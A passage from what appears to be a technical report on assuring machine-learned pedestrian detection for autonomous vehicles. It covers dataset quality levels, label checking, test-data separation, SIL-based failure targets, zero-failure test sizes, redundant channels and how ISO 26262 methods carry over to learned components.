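Five of the nine internal qualities concern the problem and its data. Problem domain analysis identifies which conditions matter, and data design determines how to represent them in a dataset. Coverage is whether there is enough data for each kind of case, and uniformity is whether the cases appear in realistic proportions. Adequacy concerns the condition of the data itself, so the loose boxes would be an adequacy problem. A diagram from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) has a longer list, with a separate entry for whether the datasets suit each external quality, such as fairness or privacy.

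Coverage and uniformity can conflict. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, a realistic set of 10,000 pedestrians contains only 20 wheelchair users, which may be too few to learn from or to test on. Adding 200 more improves coverage but makes the proportions less realistic. The team can resolve this by keeping one test set with realistic proportions to estimate the overall error rate, and separate sets for the rare cases.

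AIST derives the level from what the component must achieve, so the loose boxes would probably be held to the same level as the missing night pedestrians. The boxes would then need more work than their DSAL2 calls for. But this approach avoids badly underrating a fault, because it does not rate faults individually.

Aviation also starts from the function. Its levels run from A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied these levels to learned components in a series of concept papers, the second from March 2024. Its objectives, including those for data, become less demanding as the level falls. Someone independent of the developers has to check certain objectives at the higher levels, and some objectives are optional at the lower ones.

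In its first concept paper, from December 2021, EASA also expected to limit applications that needed level A or B, because there was too little experience with machine learning. Level B covers failures that could kill a small number of people, so a component like the pedestrian network would probably have been subject to that limit. SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for aeronautical products that use AI, which is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025, so a team should confirm the status of both documents before relying on them.

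### Countermeasures for the example

The table below applies these ideas to the example vehicle. The three columns of tasks and all their numbers are illustrative. The last column shows what SCSC recommends in version 3.7.

| Countermeasure | Low (DSAL1) | Middle (DSAL2) | High (DSAL3 and 4) | SCSC's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of conditions | Count the people in each condition | At least 20 different people for every pair of conditions | Also 20 for each dangerous combination of three, such as night, rain and dark clothing | Measure coverage; no levels given |
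| Double labelling | A second person redraws 1 percent of boxes | A second person redraws 10 percent, mostly of distant people | Two people draw every box and a third settles disagreements | No direct entry; the closest is the independent check, R at DSAL3 and HR at DSAL4 |
| Physical measurement | Measure 5 people at known distances | Measure 20 | Measure 200, by day and night, dry and wet | Ground-truth check: R at DSAL1 and 2, HR at DSAL3 and 4 |
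| Independent review | A teammate inspects a sample | Someone outside the labelling team inspects a sample | Someone outside the project also reviews the list of conditions and the split | Review: HR throughout; independent check: R at DSAL3 and HR at DSAL4 |
| Separation of test data | Keep each recording in one set | Use different streets and days | Use different districts and weeks, and a different collection crew | Avoid common data; no levels given |
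| Version control | Number each version of the dataset | Log every change and which version trained each network | Also lock the test set so that the developers cannot open it | Configuration management: HR throughout |

The team would use the high column for the night pedestrians and the near-identical frames, and the middle column for the loose boxes. Some of the work, such as version control, covers the whole collection, so the team can't do it strictly for the night images and less strictly for the boxes. The most serious fault should determine the level for this shared work.

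### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose the team describes each pedestrian by six conditions: light (two values), weather (two), clothing (two), how much of the body is visible (three), distance (three) and kind of pedestrian (five). That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 360 full combinations, and some would take months to find on real streets.

An easier target is to cover every pair of values, such as "night" with "child" or "rain" with "mostly hidden". There are only 117 pairs. Each pedestrian covers 15 of them, and 15 well-chosen pedestrians could cover them all. The team could then report 100 percent pair coverage with data for only 4 percent of the full combinations, which might not include a child in dark clothing in the rain at night. The table therefore requires several different people per pair and, at the high level, particular combinations of three values.

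To correct the night fault, the team also needs the right number of new people. If it has 10,000 labelled pedestrians and 300 of them are at night, it needs another 2,933 at night to bring the share to a quarter:

(300 + 2,933) ÷ (10,000 + 2,933) = 25 percent

The team could reach about the same share in a few minutes by adding ten copies of each existing night pedestrian. The dataset would then pass a check that counts labels, but it would contain no new people. Repeating rare images can sometimes help training by giving them more weight, but it cannot add a raincoat or a posture that isn't in the original 300. The requirement should therefore count distinct people and places.

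### Checking the labels

In double labelling, two people draw boxes around the same pedestrians without seeing each other's work. If their boxes overlap too little, a third person decides. This catches careless mistakes well, because two people are unlikely to make the same one on the same image.

Comparing two people's labels works much less well for a mistake that both were told to make. Suppose the labelling instructions ask for a margin around small figures. Both people draw the loose box from the earlier example, 40 pixels wide, and one box is 2 pixels to the left of the other. The boxes agree closely, with an overlap of 38 ÷ 42, or 90 percent, but each overlaps the pedestrian's true outline by only about 39 percent.

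A physical measurement would reveal the problem. The team can ask someone 1.7 metres tall to stand 30 metres from the camera, calculate that they should appear 68 pixels tall in the image, and compare this with the label. For the loose boxes, measuring 20 people this way could be more useful than paying for thousands of second labels. At DSAL2, SCSC recommends the ground-truth check but doesn't highly recommend it, so a team that did only the highly recommended work could skip it.

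Error seeding tests how well the checkers find errors. The team secretly adds 50 faulty boxes and counts how many the checkers find. If they find 40, they probably catch about 80 percent of similar errors. The result is weak evidence of how well they catch other kinds of errors, because checkers who notice a box around a lamp post may still accept a box that is slightly too wide.

### Separating the test data

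Keeping each recording in one set removes the near-copies that the random split created. But if the same van passes the same bus stop the next morning, both sets still contain the same shelter, parked cars and perhaps commuters. Using different streets and days for each set removes more of these similarities, and using different districts removes even more.

Greater separation between training and test data is not always better. If the vehicle will only ever work in one city, testing it in another may make it look worse than it is, because the road markings and street lamps differ. Reserving the other city's data for testing also leaves less for training. Districts of the vehicle's own city that are absent from the training data are probably a better test.

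Collecting the sets in different places also doesn't remove everything they share. If the same firm labels both sets under the same instructions, both will have loose bounding boxes, even if the streets are far apart. SCSC lists tools and techniques among the things datasets can have in common, which is useful here because most people who look for leaks only compare images.

The separation can also disappear later. Suppose vehicles in service send back images of near-misses, and the team adds them to the training set. Some will come from the test districts. Version control lets the team find out when this happened and which networks it affected, if someone recorded the location of each image.

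### Evidence that better test data changes the results

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested whether deliberately adding difficult data exposes problems that an ordinary test set misses. They borrowed from software testing the idea that a good test case is one that can reveal a defect. In their method, the team selects a measure of data quality, adds data until the measure reaches its target, checks whether the new data lowers the network's score, and repeats the process with another measure.

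They applied it to a network that recognises stop signs and another that marks railway track in images. The score for railway track is the average overlap between the areas the network marked and the correct areas.

| Network | Change to the test images | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Artificial snow | 3.33 percent missed | 32.6 percent missed |
| Stop signs | Synthetic images that trigger unusual combinations of activity in the network | 3.33 percent missed | 98.33 percent missed |
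| Stop signs | Noise designed to fool the network | Not applicable | 25.82 percent of attacked images wrongly accepted as stop signs |
| Railway track | Artificial fog | 57.68 percent overlap | 43.87 percent overlap |
| Railway track | Random noise | 57.89 percent overlap | Under 5 percent overlap |

The original 1,000 railway test images covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 percent. Someone had chosen the labels by hand and included sunny, rainy and cloudy weather, but not fog. The coverage score could not show this omission because it counts only combinations of labels on the list. The pedestrian team would have the same problem if its list left out wheelchairs.

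The snow result is another reason to report errors separately for each condition. If snow made up 5 percent of the test images, the overall miss rate would rise from 3.3 percent to only about 4.8 percent.

Sahu and Carlan also added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, and the miss rate in snow fell to 7.9 percent among the remaining images. This is an improvement for a system that can respond safely when the monitor rejects an image. But the example vehicle has no driver to take over, and a rejected image may still show someone in the street.

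These studies are good evidence that an ordinary test set can hide serious weaknesses, but they give little indication of how large the effect would be on the road. Sahu and Carlan altered existing images because they did not have the resources to collect new ones, and artificial snow may be harder or easier to see through than real snow. Some synthetic images may not resemble anything a vehicle would meet. The rule of looking for images that lower the score doesn't exclude these, since a completely black image would lower it too. Sahu and Carlan accept that someone has to check whether artificial inputs could occur in the operational design domain.

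Sahu and Carlan found the problems but did not retrain either network on snow or fog and measure it again, so their results support the countermeasures for test data more strongly than those for training data. Their experiments also did not compare levels, so they do not show that the amount of work SCSC recommends at DSAL4 gives better results than the amount at DSAL2.

### How a team can finish the list and keep the fault

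Suppose the team in the example completes every task in the high column for the night fault. Its crews find 2,933 new people at night, cover all the pairs and the dangerous combinations of three, and use different districts for testing. Two people draw every box, and an outside reviewer approves the list of conditions.

But the crews keep to main roads in every district because they can park the van there, so the training and test images both lack side streets. Main roads have bright white lamps, while many side streets have older, dimmer ones. The dataset records both as "night". The night-time score improves and every document is accurate, but the network still misses people on side streets.

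To find this gap, the reviewer needs information that didn't come from the team's own list, because rechecking the completed tasks wouldn't reveal it. For example, trip records might show that vehicles do 40 percent of their night driving on side streets, while only 5 percent of the night images were taken there. Maps, accident reports and public complaints could reveal other gaps. At DSAL4, comparing the dataset with at least one of these sources seems more valuable than a third round of label checks.

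The team should also check whether each countermeasure worked by comparing the network's errors before and after it on people who don't appear in the training data. The order of the repairs matters because two of the three faults affect the test itself. If the team tightens the training boxes while the test boxes are still loose, the network's boxes will improve but its score will fall, and someone may undo the work. If the team collects more night images before separating the training and test sets, near-copies of training images in the test data may hide any benefit.

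It is therefore better to separate the test data first, then correct the test labels, and only then work on the training data. After the first repair, the measured miss rate may rise from about 1 percent to 6 percent even though the network hasn't changed. The team should warn its managers about this, or the most useful repair on the list will look like a failure.

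## Turning a level into an error rate and a test-set size

The example's team now has a realistic miss rate of about 6 percent and must decide how low that rate has to be to justify the network's level. ISO 26262 gives no failure rate for ASIL D software, so the team has to use the rates that IEC 61508 attaches to its SILs as an unofficial reference. Suppliers often match ASIL D to SIL 3, but Lohn matches it to SIL 4, which makes the target ten times stricter.

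Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a trained network's failure probability as the combined frequency, in real use, of all the images it gets wrong. The randomness comes from which images the network receives, since it always gives the same answer to the same image.

### From failures per hour to misses per encounter

The pedestrian network runs whenever the vehicle is moving, so the IEC 61508 bands for continuous operation apply. Suppose the vehicle encounters ten pedestrians in its path every hour. Suppose also that every miss, meaning an encounter in which the network fails to report the person in time, is dangerous. Dividing the bands' hourly failure rates by ten then gives the tolerable miss rates per encounter.

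| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Misses per encounter | Upper limit in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in a million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ | One in a billion |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* gives examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where managing the doors is SIL 3 and controlling the train's speed profile is SIL 4.

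IEC 61508 has a second table for functions that are rarely called on, in which SIL 4 allows up to one failure in 10,000 demands. A team could mistakenly treat each encounter as a demand and use that table. At ten encounters an hour, it would accept one miss every 1,000 hours, a rate 100,000 times the SIL 4 limit for continuous operation.

The assumption that every miss is dangerous is cautious. If only one miss in 100 led to danger, the tolerable miss rate would be 100 times higher at every level, but the team would need evidence for that figure.

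The 6 percent also can't be compared directly with these limits, because it is measured over labelled pedestrians in single images and the network gets many images of each person. Pai works through the conversion between per-flight and per-image error rates for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to cause 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight by missing signs. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs. The component has time for 12 images of a sign, and confirms the sign if it detects it in enough of them.

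Suppose the system needs to detect the sign in at least six of the 12 images. If misses in different images were independent, the network could miss the sign in about 12 percent of images and still meet the target. If all 12 images fail together, perhaps because the sun is in the lens throughout, the network can miss it in only 0.02 percent. A per-image target is therefore meaningless without a measurement of how misses cluster.

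### The zero-failure rule

If the true chance of a miss is *p* per encounter, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the team needs enough encounters that a network as bad as *p* would get through them without a miss only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. For a miss rate of 1 percent, the exact answer is 299 encounters and the approximation gives 300.

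The table applies the rule to the upper limit of each band, which is the easiest miss rate to demonstrate. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day.

| Level | Encounters without a miss | Hours of driving | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 million | 300,000 | 30 days |
| SIL 2 | 30 million | 3 million | 300 days |
| SIL 3 | 300 million | 30 million | 8 years |
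| SIL 4 | 3 billion | 300 million | 82 years |

SIL 1 looks achievable, but a retrained network may make different mistakes, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each new version. A developer that releases a version every month would only just finish testing each version before replacing it.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give similar figures for accepting an AI system based on its service record. They ask for 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours for SIL 4, which matches the table, and 3 × 10⁶ for SIL 1, which is ten times the table's figure. Their SIL 1 figure fits the strict end of that level's band, while their SIL 4 figure fits the lenient end, so a team should check which end a quoted figure refers to. Braband and Schäbe conclude that this many failure-free hours are hard to accumulate in practice.

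### When the test finds a miss

One miss raises the required number of encounters from 3 ÷ *p* to about 4.7 ÷ *p*, and two misses raise it to about 6.3 ÷ *p*. For SIL 1, that means about 4.7 million or 6.3 million encounters instead of 3 million.

The team has to choose its pass rule before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 3 million encounters, sees one miss, and extends the test to 4.7 million without seeing another. A network with a miss rate exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing at the first stage and another 2.6 percent chance of passing at the second, so the confidence is about 92 percent instead of 95. If the engineers retrain the network to correct the miss, the retrained network has no test record.

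A network whose true miss rate is below the limit can still fail the test. If its miss rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3 ÷ *p* encounters without a miss. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 percent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends setting the acceptable risks of passing a bad system and rejecting a good one in advance, then calculating the number of tests from both. Because labelling that many cases takes so long, it suggests combining the method with simulation.

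Earlier evidence can reduce the amount of driving needed. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares several methods, including conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with prior knowledge and is meant to avoid optimistic conclusions. This could help the example's team if it has solid evidence from an earlier stage. For a new network in a new city, the prior knowledge may be little more than the developers' confidence in their own work.

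### What counts as one encounter

The rule requires independent trials. Counting images is the easiest way to reach 3 million trials, but most images show the same people as the image taken a thirtieth of a second earlier. At 30 images a second, the camera produces 3 million images in about 28 hours, and those hours contain only about 280 encounters. If the network misses none of them, the team can claim a miss rate below about 1.1 percent, which is about 11,000 times the SIL 1 limit.

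Errors in separate encounters can still share a cause. If three hundred people cross the same junction on one wet evening, the camera sees them all against the same lamps and through much the same rain on the lens, so the encounters may not be independent trials. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* allows a trip, a mission or a scenario to count as one trial if someone can justify independence at that level.

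Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much the choice of counting unit matters. They studied networks that detect cars with lidar, using two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and counted the data both by frame and by continuous recording. The recording is the defensible unit because frames from the same recording depend on each other. Counted by recording, neither dataset was large enough to show that the detector met any of the error limits they had set.

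A test also counts only the misses that somebody notices. If the people who check the recordings find 80 percent of the misses, the requirement for SIL 1 rises from 3 million encounters to 3.75 million. If they look only at images in which the network drew a box, they may find almost no misses.

### Weighting errors by expected use

Three million independent encounters on sunny afternoons would provide little evidence about the miss rate at night. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that a team's existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of real use. If the team knows the miss rate in each condition, it can correct for this by weighting each rate by how often that condition occurs in real use.

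| Condition | Share of test pedestrians | Share of real encounters | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 97 percent | 80 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Night | 3 percent | 20 percent | 3 percent |
| **Overall miss rate** | **0.19 percent** | **0.68 percent** | |

The same network is more than three times as dangerous in use as its test score suggests. Effort is better spent on reducing night misses, because halving the night miss rate would lower the weighted figure to 0.38 percent, while halving the daytime rate would lower it only to 0.64 percent.

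Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a full method on this idea, starting from the hazards of the whole system. They demonstrate it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables:

1. They list what the vehicle must do, such as keep a safe distance from a pipe.
2. They run a HAZOP to find how it could fail to do so.
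3. They write out each chain of events from cause to consequence. For example, the network takes one object for another, the path planner receives a wrong value, and the vehicle comes too close.
4. They join the chains into a fault tree.
5. They set a tolerable probability for the event at the top and divide it among the causes, trying different divisions until they find a practical one. The network's share becomes its target.

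The fifth step needs a number for the top of the tree, which Dong and colleagues did not have. They suggest comparing the vehicle with the human divers and remote operators who do the job now, but found too little data on how often those people have accidents. Their method can derive a target for the network only once the top number is set. Carmakers can set that number more easily because human drivers' accident rates are well documented, although society may expect a machine to be safer than a human driver.

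To check whether a network meets its share, Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells. They estimate how often real inputs fall into each cell and how often the network is wrong there. The overall error is the sum over all cells:

λ = Σ (share of use in cell *i*) × (error rate in cell *i*)

One test of this method used a toy problem with points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. With 62,500 cells, the estimated error was 0.49 percent. An unweighted average over the cells gave 0.30 percent, because the classifier made most of its mistakes where points were common.

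However, the classifier's ordinary test error was 1.8 percent, nearly four times the method's result. Dong and colleagues assume that the collected data follows real use, in which case both figures estimate the same quantity, so the gap needs explaining. Part of the cause may be the empty cells, which contain no labelled data. In those cells, the method treats the network's own majority answer as correct. If a pedestrian network missed nearly everyone in a dark raincoat, this rule would label such regions "no pedestrian" and count the misses as correct.

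The published margin of error is also doubtful. The table lists a variance of 0.000004, and with that value the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88 percent. The printed bound of 0.49 percent follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Real images have too many cells to check every one, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a short list of numbers (eight for the underwater vehicle) and test a random sample of cells. Their method checks only the category the network chooses and leaves its timing and the position of its boxes to other methods. For the example vehicle, a coarse table of conditions with accurate counts seems more trustworthy than a fine grid that depends on the network's outputs.

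### Whether AI needs its own SIL

Braband and Schäbe, who work for a railway supplier and an inspection company, ask "Does AI need a SIL?" and answer that it needs an ordinary one whenever its function affects safety. The hazard analysis treats the controller as a black box, so the same failure gets the same SIL whether a neural network or a hand-written program causes it. They point out that IEC 61508's advice against using AI at SIL 2 and above concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system, not AI that does the controlling.

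The system's failure budget normally covers only random hardware failures. Braband and Schäbe treat the network's errors as statistical, so the budget has to cover those errors as well.

The paper's example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements in each group follow a bell curve, and the system learns the average and spread of each curve from samples. An object from the left group has a chance α of measuring high enough to land on the wrong side of the boundary. The learned average and spread may also be off, so the calculation uses the unfavourable end of a confidence interval for each, and each interval has a chance γ of missing the true value. Adding these chances gives a total of α + 2γ.

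A rarely used SIL 1 function is allowed to fail on one demand in ten. The paper splits this failure probability equally, with 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm. The algorithm's part could then be α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

They leave SIL 4 as an exercise. Its limit is 0.0001 per demand, so the same split gives α = 0.000025. The boundary must then lie about 4.1 standard deviations from the average of the left group, compared with about 2 for SIL 1. This modest increase relies on the bell curve still being accurate where only one object in 40,000 falls, which a sample of a few thousand objects can't confirm.

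Applying the same accounting to the pedestrian network requires much more testing. A 95 percent confidence level leaves a 5 percent chance of being wrong, which is 50,000 times the SIL 1 budget per encounter. If the team splits that budget equally between the miss rate and the chance that its bound is wrong, the requirement rises from 3 million encounters to about 29 million. This is very cautious, because it assumes that the network would miss everyone if the bound were wrong. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that using γ as a probability in this way requires a Bayesian interpretation with a suitable prior.

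The budget covers only part of what can go wrong in learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three sources of error. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training data is only a sample, and training may stop before it finds the best version of the model. In the sorting example, γ allows for the limited sample, but nothing in the sum allows for a curve of the wrong shape, so an assessor has to be satisfied with the model before relying on the calculation.

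Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid this burden. Either the AI has no critical consequences and needs no SIL, or a simple conventional system with the required SIL checks every dangerous decision and can block it. The second option works better for needless braking than for missed pedestrians, because when the AI misses a pedestrian, the checker has no decision to block.

An experiment with simulated trains had the same difficulty. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), a network detected railway signals and two checks filtered its detections. One accepted signals only at positions marked on a map, and the other required separate confirmation of each detection. Over 500 simulated runs for each arrangement, both checks effectively removed false signals. But the train could still pass a missed signal, and the likelihood of a safety-critical situation remained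 high. The two checks together did worse than the map check alone, possibly because each additional filter can also discard correct detections.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The arithmetic so far assumes that the team can test the network in the conditions where it will be used. In 2020, Lohn examined what happens when those conditions differ from the training data. He tested five well-known image classifiers on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, which he degraded in ten ways at ten strengths each, including blur, noise, darkness and blocked-out patches. He did not retrain the networks.

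Accuracy usually fell gradually. Two of the five networks were relatively robust to changes in brightness, and two others to noise. All five were less accurate with many small patches, similar to snowflakes, than with one large patch that hid about the same area.

Lohn concluded that these networks were less brittle than people claimed but had high error rates to begin with. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time still gave a wrong first answer more than 10 percent of the time. A system that processes ten images a second would need 99.999997 percent accuracy to fail only once in 1,000 hours, and even that failure rate is 100 times the SIL 1 limit. Those classifier error rates are now out of date, but the calculation still applies to any network if every wrong answer counts as a failure. Lohn also suggested a new kind of SIL that sets a separate acceptable failure rate for each degree of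 departure from the training data.

Patel and Jung's results show why a gradual decline can still be a safety problem. Their detector combines several separately trained networks and rejects a detection when they disagree too much or have too little confidence. They chose cut-offs that kept wrong detections within set limits at close range or in clear weather, then used the same cut-offs at long range or in rain. Wrong detections, counted by frame, exceeded some of the limits in both conditions.

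In rain, the uncertainty values separated correct detections from wrong ones as well as before, but the fixed cut-off no longer kept the errors within the limit. A team that monitored only a commonly used overall score would have missed this failure.

The cut-offs that stayed within the limit in the new condition rejected most of the correct detections. Patel and Jung's target applies only to wrong detections, so a detector can meet it by reporting almost nothing. A team should therefore always report the share of missed objects as well.

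The evidence was weaker when Patel and Jung counted by recording instead of by frame, and they could not show that the detector exceeded the limits in the new conditions either. Their data therefore do not establish how badly rain affects this detector, but they do show that a pass in clear weather is no evidence of a pass in rain. In the example, the team needs a separate result for rain at night, with its own count of independent encounters.

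### What a second channel adds

A second channel can greatly reduce the testing that SIL 4 requires. If the camera network and the lidar channel can each trigger the brakes and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a pedestrian is the product of the two miss rates. Two channels that each miss about one pedestrian in 32,000 would therefore both miss the same pedestrian about once in a billion encounters. The zero-failure rule then requires about 95,000 encounters per channel, instead of 3 billion for a single channel, or about 117,000 per channel if the team wants 95 percent confidence in both results together.

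Like splitting an ASIL, combining two channels depends on their misses being independent. If each channel has a miss rate of *q* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss is *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). If ρ is positive, the second term dominates when *q* is very small.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both channels miss | Compared with the SIL 4 limit |
|---|---|---|
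| 0 | 1 in a billion | At the limit |
| 0.01 | 1 in 3.2 million | About 320 times too high |
| 0.60 | 1 in 53,000 | About 19,000 times too high |

The last row uses the correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured on simple images. At that correlation, the second channel cuts the miss rate by less than half, and even a correlation of 0.01 removes most of the benefit.

Channels can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in heavy rain at night, and each channel misses 1 percent of people then and nobody otherwise. Each has an overall miss rate of one in 100,000, so a team that assumes independence will calculate a joint rate of one in 10 billion, ten times better than the SIL 4 limit. But both channels miss people only in the same conditions, so the true joint rate is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million, which is 100 times worse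 than the limit.

The team can look for this by testing both channels together in the hard conditions. If the channels never fail together in any other conditions, the joint miss rate in heavy rain at night can be as high as one in a million, and 3 million such encounters without a joint miss would demonstrate that rate. Only 1 encounter in 1,000 happens in heavy rain at night, so ordinary driving would take 3 billion encounters to supply them. The team would have to seek out rain at night, stage the encounters or simulate them. It would also need separate evidence that the channels don't fail together in the other 999 of every 1,000 encounters.

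## Which software assurance methods carry over to learned components

The example's fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have to drive for eight years without missing a pedestrian to demonstrate SIL 3, so the safety case for the pedestrian network cannot rest on testing alone. Developers of conventional software have the same problem and rely on rigorous development instead.

Salay and Czarnecki use the term "safety assurance principle" for the premise that adequate rigour makes the remaining risk acceptable. Methods such as coding rules prevent mistakes, reviews and tests find them, and fault tolerance stops the remaining ones from causing harm.

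The premise holds only if each method works on the component in question and adds something the others don't. Suppose a review and a test each find half of the mistakes. Together they miss a quarter of the mistakes if what one finds is independent of what the other finds, but half if they both find the same ones.

### Evidence from conventional software

There is little direct evidence that software developed to a higher assurance level has fewer dangerous failures. Testing this properly would mean developing the same software several times at different levels, then running each version long enough to count its dangerous failures. Service records can't replace that experiment, because software at the highest levels also tends to get simpler designs, more experienced engineers and more money.

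The UK Ministry of Defence commissioned an analysis of the critical software on the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, after the developers had finished it. Amey's *Correctness by Construction* (2002) reports no statistically significant difference in remaining errors between code developed to aviation's level A and code developed to level B. Amey worked for a company that sold another way of developing such software, and an error in the code may never endanger a flight. Still, the result casts some doubt on the premise that stricter levels make software safer, because level A requires more work than level B.

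Critics of safety integrity levels (SILs) object to the circular use of failure rates that nobody has measured. Defenders can reply that a level is useful even if it predicts nothing, because it sets a minimum amount of work and directs effort to the riskiest parts. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it can no longer quote the failure rate.

Critics also point out that the standards define their levels differently, so "SIL 3" means little unless the developer names the standard. It is harder to prevent a team from completing every method on the list but doing each one badly. The usual safeguard is an independent assessor, who can check what a review found as well as whether it took place. To judge a review of a learned component, the assessor first has to know what a good one would look like.

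Another common objection is that a fixed list of methods may not be enough for a very large, complex program. ISO 26262 addresses this by requiring developers to limit the size of components and give each one a coherent job. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that this is hard to apply to a learned component because assessors may be unable to judge its complexity.

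### How ISO 26262 marks its methods

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, contains tables of methods with a mark for each ASIL. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation for or against. The table on handling errors in the software architecture looks like this:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as returning to an earlier valid state | + | + | + | + |
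| Graceful degradation (keeping the most important functions running) | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Adding an attentive driver lowered the example's missed-pedestrian hazard from ASIL D to C. In this table, that would change only independent redundancy, from highly recommended to recommended.

All four methods can work with a learned component because they deal with errors that come from outside it. Most of the other tables cover what happens inside a component, where Salay and Czarnecki found more difficulty.

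### Sorting the methods one by one

The 2017 paper considered 75 software techniques in Part 6. Of these, 34 apply to a single software unit, which is where Salay and colleagues assumed developers would use machine learning. They classified each of the 34 as directly applicable, applicable after adaptation, or not applicable.

About 40 percent of the techniques, or roughly 14, were not applicable. These techniques, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, depend on written code. The other 20 or so either applied directly or needed adaptation. Most of those that applied directly treat the component as a closed box, so it doesn't matter how the developers built it. Many highly recommended techniques also applied directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so they help less at the higher ASILs, where the risk is greater.

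The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki covered all of Part 6 and counted 83 methods, which matches the earlier 75 plus eight coding guidelines. Both studies used the 2011 edition, so a team working to the 2018 edition should check the tables again. The later report's judgements on the 34 unit-level methods were as follows:

| Group | Methods | Judgement for learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of describing the design | 4 | Developers already use all of them |
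| Design and coding principles | 10 | Poor fit, because they assume languages such as C |
| Verification of the design and code | 8 | Mostly possible in principle, but reviews require a model that people can interpret |
| Unit testing | 5 | Two apply directly, two with limits or changes, and one does not apply |
| Deriving test cases | 4 | Apply as far as the team can write a specification |
| Structural coverage | 3 | Need substitutes for most models |

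Some software assurance methods could carry over to learned components in principle but still need a lot of research. One example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a component has a required property. According to the National Academies, existing proofs for neural networks cover only narrow kinds of changes to images and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

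Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much would remain if a component lacked either a specification or an internal structure people can interpret. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| Component | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret it | 50 percent | 52 percent |
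| Has a specification, but people cannot interpret it | 26 percent | 97 percent |

The pedestrian network lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable structure. Lacking both can't leave more usable methods than lacking one, so at most 26 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods would remain. A partial specification would recover some of the others. These percentages are shares of the listed methods and don't measure how many mistakes the remaining methods would find. If one of the lost methods catches most dangerous errors, losing it matters much more than its share of the list suggests.

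These judgements come from a small group of researchers, but other experts have reached similar ones. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) combined a literature review with workshops for Swedish automotive experts and concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with how deep networks work.

### What the proposals would change

The 2017 paper suggests basing requirements on what each technique is meant to achieve. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code clearer, so the standard could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers choose ones that suit a network. This would also help programmers who use languages unlike C. But someone must decide which techniques count as accepted, and machine learning has few established candidates.

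Salay and colleagues also advise against training one network to handle every step from camera image to steering command. Such a system has no stable internal components to check, since retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange its structure arbitrarily. The example vehicle follows this advice by using conventional software for tracking and braking.

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki added requirements of their own:

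- Developers should use machine learning only if they can't acceptably program the safety requirement. Finding every obstacle within 10 metres could be programmed using lidar or radar, while recognising every pedestrian could not.
- They should write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements for the dataset.
- They should choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and justify any other choice in the assurance case.
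- They should check whether the training procedure takes safety into account, for example by penalising dangerous errors more heavily.
- They should investigate why each test passed or failed.

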